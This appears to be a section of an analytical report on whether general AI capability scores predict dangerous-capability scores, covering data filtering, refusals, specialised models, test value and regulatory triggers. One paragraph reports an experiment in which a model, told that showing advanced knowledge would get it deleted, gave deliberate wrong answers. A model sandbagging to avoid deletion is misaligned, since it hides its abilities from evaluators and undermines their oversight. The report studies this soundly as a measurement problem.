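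Outsiders rarely know how much filtering a model has had. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A forecaster who relies on general capability therefore can't easily tell which models to treat as exceptions.

### Beam's missing cyber material

Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, is a much larger example. Reflection AI curated Beam's training data to exclude collections of exploits, malware source code and accounts of attackers' methods. It also trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests.

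Beam doesn't obviously rank lower in hacking than in general capability, though we would expect it to if the exclusion had worked as well as the biology filter. It ranks sixth of the eight models compared earlier on both general science benchmarks. It also ranks sixth on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, with a score of 80.1%. On 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, it beat the other Western open-weight models and trailed the leading open-weight ones, roughly as expected from its general scores.

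Beam's results by difficulty are stranger. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, while most other models solved all or nearly all of them. It solved about half of the 21 medium challenges and failed the single expert one, but it ranked second among the models on the 14 hard ones. We wouldn't expect a model that simply lacked hacking skill to fail five easy challenges and still do better than most on the hard ones. Refusals, gaps in Beam's knowledge of standard exploits, or trouble with the software that ran the tests could explain this pattern. We can't separate these explanations without a record of why each attempt failed.

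In Irregular's evaluation, Beam's average success rate ranged from 43% to 60% across types of individual task, but it completed none of the long attack scenarios. That failure is weak evidence that the missing data left a gap, because the other open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison also solved few of the long scenarios.

We can't measure what the exclusion did because there is no version of Beam trained with the excluded material. The exclusion may also have been fairly limited, since Reflection AI leaves pretraining filters tailored to individual harms to future models. Even a clear gap in hacking scores wouldn't have shown that a filter caused it, because a large gap appeared in chemistry without a tailored filter. Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions and GLM-5.2 scored 77.5%, although the two are within a point of each other on GPQA Diamond.

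### Refusals

A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer, so it lowers the hazard score without telling us whether the model could have answered. If a model refuses questions at random,

measured score = score on the questions it answers × (1 − refusal rate)

A model that would get 60% right on a dangerous-capability test but refuses 40% of the questions scores 36%. Its general score is unaffected, so the refusals look like a 24-point weakness in that domain.

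Refusals slightly lowered Beam's score on World-Class Biology. Beam refused to answer 4.9% of the questions and scored 37.9%. Counting only the questions it answered raises its score to 39.8% and moves it from eighth to sixth among thirteen models. But models don't refuse at random, and Reflection AI points out that excluding refusals means scoring different models on different questions.

Giving a range is safer. Counting every refused question as wrong gives Beam a score of 37.9%, and counting them all as right gives 42.8%. The range is useful when refusals are rare, but for a model that refuses 90% of attempts, as Claude Opus 4 did on the DNA screening task, it covers nearly the whole scale from 0% to 100%.

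Some test formats prevent a model from refusing. In its chemistry test, Reflection AI compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the four answer letters, rather than asking for a written reply. But this only works for multiple-choice questions, and the hardest hazard tests require the model to carry out a task.

Deliberate wrong answers are a harder problem because they look like ignorance. When Reflection AI told models that showing advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion, Beam gave wrong answers often enough to measure. A second model could detect this with high accuracy by reading Beam's output. GLM-5.3-Flash, tested in the same way, didn't do so often enough to measure. The situation was artificial, but it shows that two models with the same knowledge could get different hazard scores for reasons unrelated to ability.

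### Specialised models

Targeted training can also push an ability up. Reflection AI put unusual emphasis on mathematics, science and coding when it trained the base version of Beam, and compared the result with three other large base models:

| Base model | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Competition maths (AIME 2026) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
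| Beam | 90.3% | 86.6% | 72.6% | 63.7% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.2% | 85.6% | 73.5% | 1.9% | 38.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 90.5% | 88.5% | 79.1% | 3.2% | 38.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89.8% | 81.3% | 68.5% | 11.5% | 39.6% |

Beam scores about the same as the other three models on common sense, trivia and broad knowledge, but more than 50 points higher than each of them on competition mathematics. Some of that gap may come from practice at writing out long solutions, which the other developers add later in training, and some of the scores come from tests run under different conditions. Still, a forecast of Beam's mathematics score from its other three scores would have been far too low.

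The pattern also appears in finished models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks fifth of the eight open-weight models on the two general science benchmarks but has the highest score on Terminal-Bench (90.6%) and on DeepSWE, a software engineering test (74.2%).

A developer could do the same for hacking. Software engineering suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether code passes its tests, and success in a capture-the-flag exercise is just as easy to check. The resulting model might have ordinary scores in science and general knowledge, so a forecast based on those scores would underestimate its hacking ability. A general score that included many coding tests would predict it better, because coding and hacking skills overlap so much.

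Some biology models are a more extreme case because they learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They can suggest a new sequence or estimate the effect of a mutation, but they can't read a question in English, so they have no score on MMLU, GPQA Diamond or any other general benchmark. Without a general score, we can't calculate their residual, and the only way to assess them is to test what they do with sequences.

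Li and colleagues distinguish between AI that gives more people access to known biological threats and AI that opens up new areas of biology, for example by speeding up computer modelling. A chatbot that explains laboratory methods mainly widens access, while a sequence model is better suited to opening up new areas. A language model can also run a sequence model as a tool. The language model's general capability may then predict how well it uses the tool, but not how powerful the tool is.

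### Can reasoning rebuild missing knowledge?

One objection to filtering is that a sufficiently capable model could work out what its developer left out of the training data. Hazard scores would then catch up with general capability as models improved.

The catch-up could be fast because the chances of getting each part right multiply, as they do in long cyberattacks. If a task needs five facts that the filter removed, a model that can work out each fact 50% of the time succeeds in about 3% of attempts, while a model that can work out each one 90% of the time succeeds in about 59%. So a filter that looks very effective on a weak model might do little to a strong one.

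This objection is stronger when the missing facts can be worked out from the model's remaining knowledge and when wrong guesses show up quickly. It fits hacking best, because most of the skill is ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove, and a computer shows within seconds whether an attempt has worked. We would expect Beam's fairly normal cyber ranking if general coding ability had made up for the missing material, but also if the exclusion had been too limited to matter.

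Biology tasks that consist mainly of computation fit it fairly well too. On ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task, Beam passed 82% of its completed attempts and solved all ten targets at least once. The method follows standard rules, and a program can check the result.

General reasoning is least able to make up for omitted training material in laboratory virology. Researchers often found by experiment why a particular virus grows badly in a particular type of cell, and reasoning from general principles would not reliably produce the answer. A wrong guess may also waste days of work before anyone notices. Chemistry is probably an intermediate case, because general principles predict many reactions but not the practical difficulties of carrying them out. The question hardly applies to persuasion, because a model learns to argue from ordinary text and there is no separate body of hazardous material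 to leave out.

Internet access weakens filtering for every kind of factual knowledge, because a model can look up facts it can't work out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model would add little. Their argument is convincing when the answer is in one obvious place, but less so when it is scattered across dozens of technical papers that a novice couldn't follow.

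The experiments with 6.9-billion-parameter models can't show whether reasoning can make up for knowledge filtered out of the training data, because models of that size reason poorly. A better experiment would train pairs of models at several sizes, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and give both the same hazard test with and without access to search. If the gap between their scores narrowed as the models grew, even without search, reasoning would be making up for the missing knowledge, whereas a gap that narrowed only with search would mean the larger models were just better at looking things up.

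## When is a domain-specific test still worth running?

A domain-specific test is worth running when its result could change a decision. The test's value depends on how closely hazard scores follow general capability, how near the model is to a danger threshold, how serious a wrong decision would be, and how reliable the test is. Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar problem, which is whether an employer who already knows an applicant's general ability gains anything by testing narrower ones.

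### Incremental validity

Researchers usually express incremental validity, the improvement a test makes to an existing prediction, as the rise in explained variance:

ΔR² = R² (general score and hazard test) − R² (general score alone)

With one general score G, one hazard test H and an outcome Y, the rise is

ΔR² = (r_HY − r_GY × r_GH)² / (1 − r_GH²)

where r_HY is the correlation between the hazard test and the outcome, and likewise for the other pairs. The product r_GY × r_GH is the correlation we would expect between the hazard test and the outcome if the general score accounted for the whole link between them.

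Suppose the general score correlates at 0.6 with the outcome and at 0.8 with the hazard test. If the hazard test correlates at 0.7 with the outcome, adding it raises the explained variance from 36% to 49%. If it correlates at 0.5, adding it raises the explained variance by only a tenth of a percentage point, because we would expect a correlation of 0.48 (0.6 × 0.8) even if the test were related to the outcome only through the general score.

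For AI, the outcome we care about is how much a model would help someone cause harm, and nobody has measured that across many models. The randomised biology trial with novices came closest, but it compared novices who had access to models with novices who didn't, rather than comparing models with each other. The correlations between general capability and hazard scores show how much information a hazard test could add, but not how much of that information concerns real harm.

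### The case from human testing

The best-known evidence that specific tests add little comes from the US Air Force. In *Differential Validity of a Differential Aptitude Test*, Ree and Earles (1990) analysed about 78,000 recruits' scores on ten aptitude tests, ranging from word knowledge and arithmetic to car repair and clerical speed. They extracted ten principal components, using weights from a national sample of young people. The first, which they took as a measure of general ability, explained 64% of the variance in the test scores. They then used the components to predict the recruits' final grades in training for 89 jobs.

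General ability was the best single predictor for every job. Adding the other components improved the prediction for about three-quarters of the jobs, but R² rose by only about 0.022 on average. In an article published the following year, they summed up the result as "not much more than g", where g is Spearman's symbol for the general factor.

A gain of that size would barely improve predictions of hazard scores. If general capability explained 81% of the variance and a further measure raised this to 83.2%, the typical residual would shrink from 0.44 to 0.41 standard deviations. Ree and Earles pointed out that small gains can still be useful across large groups, such as all applicants for military service. A developer deciding about one model doesn't have the benefit of large numbers, though a single mistake may do far more harm.

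The main challenge to relying on a general factor alone comes from *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Nye, Ma and Wee, 2022), which pooled results from many earlier studies. A general ability test alone explained 12% of the variance in training performance, and adding six narrower abilities raised this to 45%. For performance of the job's main tasks, adding them raised the variance explained by 16 percentage points.

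Nye and colleagues argue that earlier studies found specific abilities added little beyond general ability because the Air Force's tests mostly measured abilities that correlate strongly with it. In the pooled data, quantitative knowledge had a correlation of 0.85 with general ability, while general knowledge and processing speed had correlations of only about 0.5. The latter two contributed the most once the analysis allowed for the overlap among abilities.

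However, the 33-point gain probably exaggerates the importance of narrow abilities. Nye and colleagues warn that overlapping predictors distort this kind of regression. In theirs, the weight on general ability became strongly negative, as if more able people learned less in training. When they used a method designed for overlapping predictors, the weight returned to about zero. They also estimated general ability differently, from what the six narrow abilities had in common. This estimate correlated 0.57 with training performance, which implies that it explained about 32% of the variance on its own. Adding the narrow abilities raised the total to 37%, a gain of only about 5 points. Much of the original gain therefore seems to come from a better measure of general ability.

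A hazard test for AI models can add the most information when it measures something that ordinary benchmarks leave out. But a test may also appear to add information only because the general score is a poor measure of general capability.

In *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?*, Kevin Murphy argues that the Air Force findings and others like them led to a premature decline in research on specific abilities. Hazard testing could decline in the same way. If developers stopped running the tests because general capability predicted the scores, nobody would have the new scores needed to check whether the prediction still held.

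### Measurement error

Errors in the general score can make a redundant hazard test look useful. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise in hot weather, but neither affects the other. Across 120 simulated days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. Because the ratings were an imperfect measure of temperature, ice cream sales still provided information about it that the ratings missed.

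In 92% of 10,000 simulation runs, ice cream sales appeared to add predictive information beyond the heat ratings. More data makes this mistake more likely, because the leftover correlation is easier to detect in a larger sample. The remedy is to measure the control variable more accurately or to include its measurement error in the statistical model.

The same thing can happen with a hazard test that measures only general capability. Suppose true general capability has a correlation of 0.8 with the harm a model could do, and that 80% of the variance in hazard scores reflects true general capability and the rest is noise. If 90% of the variance in general scores also reflects true general capability, the hazard test adds 1.8 percentage points to the explained variance in harm, close to the average gain in the Air Force study. If only 60% does, the hazard test adds 16 points. In both cases,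 a second general test with the same share of noise as the hazard test would have added exactly as much.

General scores can be noisier than they look. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of the same benchmark can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that different testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points. This noise matters more when comparing similar models. A 90% interval four points wide on the ECI implies a standard error of about 1.2 points. Error of that size accounts for 16% of the variance among models whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, but a negligible share across models from many years.

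Noise in the hazard test has the opposite effect and can hide a real residual. In the earlier example of a 100-question hazard test, the residuals had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about 5. Only about 42% of the variance in the residuals would be real, so a model that scored 10 points above its prediction would, on average, beat it by only about 4 points on new questions. With 400 questions, about 74% of the variance would be real.

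*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) provides an AI example of a specific test that may add information. Dai and Fan gave 205 models long strings of identical items and asked how many there were. The typical model could count reliably up to about 50 items, and the best reached 627. Counting ability was related to METR's time horizon even after they controlled for general capability. Scores on knowledge and coding benchmarks were related to counting only weakly or only through general capability.

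Noise in the general score probably doesn't fully explain the result, because noise should have left a relationship with the knowledge and coding benchmarks too. But with several benchmarks to compare, one could have stood out by chance. Dai and Fan don't claim that long tasks require counting, and neither test measures a dangerous capability. Their result shows that a narrow test that takes few resources might help predict the results of one that takes many, which is what a developer would want from a quick hazard test.

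### How close is the model to the threshold?

Explained variance describes how well a test predicts across a whole group of models, but a developer has to decide about one model at a time. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model whose dangerous ability exceeds some threshold. Put that ability on a scale where its standard deviation among models is 1. If it has a correlation of r with general capability and the residuals follow a normal distribution, then

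chance of exceeding the threshold = 1 − Φ(d / √(1 − r²))

Here d is how far the predicted ability falls below the threshold, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

At r = 0.9, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.44, so a model predicted to fall 0.2 standard deviations below the threshold has a 32% chance of exceeding it. Even at r = 0.97, when general capability explains 94% of the variance, the chance is 21%. But a model predicted to fall one standard deviation below the threshold has only about a 1% chance of exceeding it at r = 0.9. General capability predicts both models' dangerous abilities equally well, but it is a good enough guide only for the model far below the threshold.

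### What is a test worth?

We can turn these chances into the value of a test. Suppose safeguards cost 10 and fully prevent the harm, while releasing a dangerous model without them costs 100. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. Without a test, the developer's best choice costs either 10 (for the safeguards) or 100p (the expected harm), whichever is lower. With a perfect test, the developer pays for safeguards only when the model needs them, at an average cost of 10p. The test therefore saves

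value of a perfect test = min(10, 100p) − 10p

Without a test, the developer would pay 10 for safeguards on a model with a 32% chance of being dangerous. Testing would lower the expected cost to 3.2, a saving of 6.8. For a model with a 1% chance, the untested choice would be to skip safeguards and accept an expected harm of 1. Testing would lower the expected cost to 0.1, a saving of 0.9. A test that cost 2 would therefore be worth running on the first model but not on the second.

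The table gives the chance of danger, and the value of a perfect test, for different predictions:

| Predicted ability, in standard deviations | Chance of danger, r = 0.9 | Value of test | Chance of danger, r = 0.97 | Value of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 above the threshold | 87% | 1.3 | 98% | 0.2 |
| At the threshold | 50% | 5.0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 0.2 below | 32% | 6.8 | 21% | 7.9 |
| 0.5 below | 13% | 8.7 | 2% | 1.8 |
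| 1.0 below | 1% | 0.9 | Under 0.01% | 0.0 |

A stronger correlation can make the test more valuable. For a model predicted to fall 0.2 below the threshold, the test is worth more at r = 0.97 than at r = 0.9. A perfect test is worth the most when the developer would otherwise be indifferent between using safeguards and going without them. With these costs, that happens when the chance of danger is 10%. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.97 lowers the chance from 32% to 21%, which is closer to 10%.

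A stronger correlation narrows the range of models worth testing. If the test costs 2 and r = 0.9, it is worth running for any model predicted to fall between 0.88 standard deviations below the threshold and 0.37 above it. At r = 0.97, the range shrinks to between 0.49 below and 0.20 above. On a hazard test with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the range narrows from about 19 points wide to about 10.

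The value of a test also depends on the stakes. If missing a dangerous model caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, even a 1% chance of danger would justify safeguards, and a perfect test would reduce the expected loss by 9.9. Developers should therefore keep testing further below the threshold for capabilities that could cause more harm.

### Imperfect tests and unusual models

Real tests make mistakes, which can remove most of the benefit. Suppose a test misses one in five dangerous models and wrongly flags one in ten harmless ones:

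| Chance of danger before the test | Cost without a test | Cost when following the test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10.0 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 13% | 10.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.3 | None |

At a 32% chance of danger, a perfect test saved 6.8, but this one saves almost nothing. The developer would have used safeguards without the test, and trusting it means releasing some dangerous models without those safeguards. At a 1% chance, most of the models it flags are harmless, so the developer is better off ignoring it. At chances between these two, it still saves a lot. The case for running a hazard test is therefore much weaker if refusals or deliberate wrong answers often hide what a model can do.

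The normal distribution also doesn't account for models that a developer has deliberately trained in one domain. Suppose one model in 50 has had training that raises its dangerous ability by two standard deviations, and nobody outside the company knows which one. At r = 0.9, a model predicted to fall one standard deviation below the threshold then has about a 3% chance of exceeding it, up from 1%. Nearly two-thirds of that risk comes from the specially trained models. A perfect test would now be worth about 2.7 instead of 0.9, enough to justify its cost of 2.

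Information about training could replace some of this testing. A developer that knows it did nothing unusual in training the model on biology can rely more on the prediction from general capability than a regulator or other outsider can.

### What general scores can do

General scores are useful for deciding when to run a hazard test. Developers already run general benchmarks throughout training, so getting the scores adds almost no expense. Hazard tests may need experts, secure facilities or, for a trial like the one in biology, more than a hundred volunteers. A developer can track the general score during training and run the hazard tests once the predicted hazard comes within a safety margin of the threshold.

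A weaker correlation requires a wider margin. To keep the chance of missing a dangerous model below 1%, the developer needs a margin of 2.33 residual standard deviations, which is about 1 standard deviation of hazard scores at r = 0.9, or 0.57 at r = 0.97. If the threshold is a score of 60% and hazard scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, testing should start at a predicted score of about 45% at r = 0.9 and 51% at r = 0.97. On the hazard curve used earlier to convert residuals into months, rising from 45% to 60% takes about five months at the pace of the best models.

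General scores can also help a regulator choose which of many models to test first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used BenchPress to fill in missing scores, and it ranked two models on the same benchmark correctly in 92.1% of comparisons, allowing a margin of five points. That is accurate enough for setting priorities, although their benchmarks include few hazard tests.

A general score may also be the only warning of a hazard that nobody has thought to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Most of the policies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks, because they concentrate on a fixed list of hazards such as biological weapons and hacking. A sharp rise in general capability is a reason to look for hazards outside that list.

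### What needs a domain test

A domain-specific test is still needed to find the general score at which a model becomes dangerous. One of the cyber thresholds in Meta's safety policy is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Matching that threshold to an ECI score requires watching models of different general ability attempt attacks. When Meta gave its Code World Model and three other open-weight models ten practice machines to break into, each model completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average, but none took over any of the machines. A forecaster could use results like these to estimate how much more capable a model would have to be to reach the threshold.

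Even a test in the right domain can be a poor guide if it measures the wrong thing. Of the four models, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score on WMDP's multiple-choice cyber questions (70.5%) and gpt-oss-120b the lowest (61.4%). On Cybench, where models have to carry out attacks, the order was reversed, with gpt-oss-120b solving 11 of the 40 tasks and Llama 4 Maverick solving 7. A four-task difference could easily be chance, but these results give no reason to replace the attack tasks with multiple-choice questions.

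The prediction also has to be recalibrated as training methods change. Suppose a new method raises every model's hacking ability by half a standard deviation more than expected from its general score. At r = 0.9, a model that the old curve places one standard deviation below the threshold then has a 13% chance of exceeding it, not 1%. Running the hazard test on four new models would estimate the shift with a standard error of about 0.22 if their residuals were independent, which would usually be enough to notice that the old curve was wrong. Such checks are needed because forecasts can be too low, as some were for Cybench.

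Domain tests are also the only direct way to find outliers, and they help developers choose safeguards. Two models with the same ECI could need different protections. If one can troubleshoot virology experiments but is poor at developing exploits, stricter filtering of biology requests makes more sense for it than new limits on coding. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that benchmark results influence what developers choose to improve, an effect that predicted scores might not have. A published hacking score, for example, could lead a developer to add safeguards or to compete for a higher score.

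### Compute and capability triggers

Companies and governments already use general measures, the simplest of which is training compute, to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the people drafting the safety rules under the Act said they had assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They thought the threshold might have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but doubted that it would stay well targeted.

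A compute threshold is practical because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use. But the rule relies on two predictions, one from compute to general capability and another from general capability to hazard. If the first correlation is 0.8, the second is 0.9, and compute has no other link to the hazard, then compute's correlation with the hazard is only 0.72. A model predicted to fall one standard deviation below the hazard threshold would have about a 7% chance of exceeding it, compared with 1% when the prediction uses general capability directly. More efficient training adds to the problem, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

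Anthropic tried to allow for this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy. The October 2024 version called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable on automated tests in risk-relevant domains. It defined this as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques also triggered a full assessment.

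That policy assumed that, between one assessment and the next, no dangerous ability would get ahead of the general trend by more than the safety margin. In the example above, the margin at r = 0.9 equaled about five months of progress, so six months of progress between assessments would have exceeded it. The tests in risk-relevant domains reduced the danger because they could detect a domain-specific jump that general benchmarks would miss.

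Anthropic now uses an index of the same type as the ECI. Its advantage over compute is that it rises when a model improves for any reason, including better training after the main run. But a jump in one domain barely moves an average over many benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's cyber trend, and a developer using a general index to decide when to run cyber tests could have missed much of that lead. It is therefore safer to use a general index to justify running extra tests than to justify skipping them.

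### Light tests before deep ones

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's safety requirements. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at triggers they choose. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model. If a lighter test gives worrying results, the company carries out a broader assessment. Companies must also complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, though they needn't repeat earlier work that is still valid.

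This arrangement requires only a modest assumption about residuals. If a model develops an unusual ability that the light tests miss, the full assessment before release should still find it. The remaining risk is during development, when staff or the company's automated systems may already be using the model. Light tests that include a short exercise in each hazardous domain would reduce this risk more than general benchmarks alone.

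The Code also expects developers to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A general capability score might do that for a small model far below every threshold, but not for a leading model. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may express this estimate as a range or a probability distribution. Forecasts based on general capability are well suited to this, as long as the range allows for residuals as well as uncertainty about general progress.

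### Models that count as "similarly safe"

The Code relies more heavily on comparisons between models in its rules on outside testing. Normally, independent evaluators must assess a model. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that a developer can claim an exemption by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly through comparable benchmark performance. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers also need not publish summaries of safety documents for models that are "similarly safe or safer". METR (2025) includes a section on such models in its example of a company safety framework.

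This rule assumes less when the benchmarks test the hazard in question, because two models with similar scores then probably have similar dangerous abilities, within the limits of the tests. If the benchmarks measure only general capability, the rule also assumes that the two models have similar residuals, which are the gaps between their actual dangerous-capability scores and the scores that general capability predicts.

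That is a strong assumption for unrelated models. At r = 0.9, the gap in dangerous ability between two models with identical general capability has a standard deviation of 0.62, or about 9 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. The new model has about a one-in-five chance of exceeding the reference model by at least half a standard deviation. The assumption is more reasonable for close relatives, such as two versions of one model. If their residuals have a correlation of 0.8, the chance falls to about 4%. But targeted training can eliminate even that correlation, so a developer claiming the exemption should show that none of the new model's training was aimed at the hazardous domain.

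### Comparisons with rival models

Before releasing its Code World Model, Meta compared it with three existing open-weight models on cyber, biology and chemistry tests. The model generally scored at or below their level, so Meta concluded that releasing it would not add to existing risks.

This approach hardly depends on the general factor, since Meta measured hazard scores directly. Its weakness is that the tests are imprecise. A model that fails on all ten practice machines could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%. Each of the four models solved one or two of the twelve exploit-writing tasks, so the results could not reveal a moderate difference between them. Meta also didn't test what someone could do by retraining the model to remove its safeguards.

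Comparing a model with its rivals also doesn't show whether the existing level of risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If each company may release a model that scores up to 3 points higher on a hazard test than the most dangerous model already available, five such releases could raise the highest score by 15 points, one standard deviation in the earlier example, without any company breaking the rule. A fixed threshold would prevent this, but all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" in their policies without explaining how to measure them.
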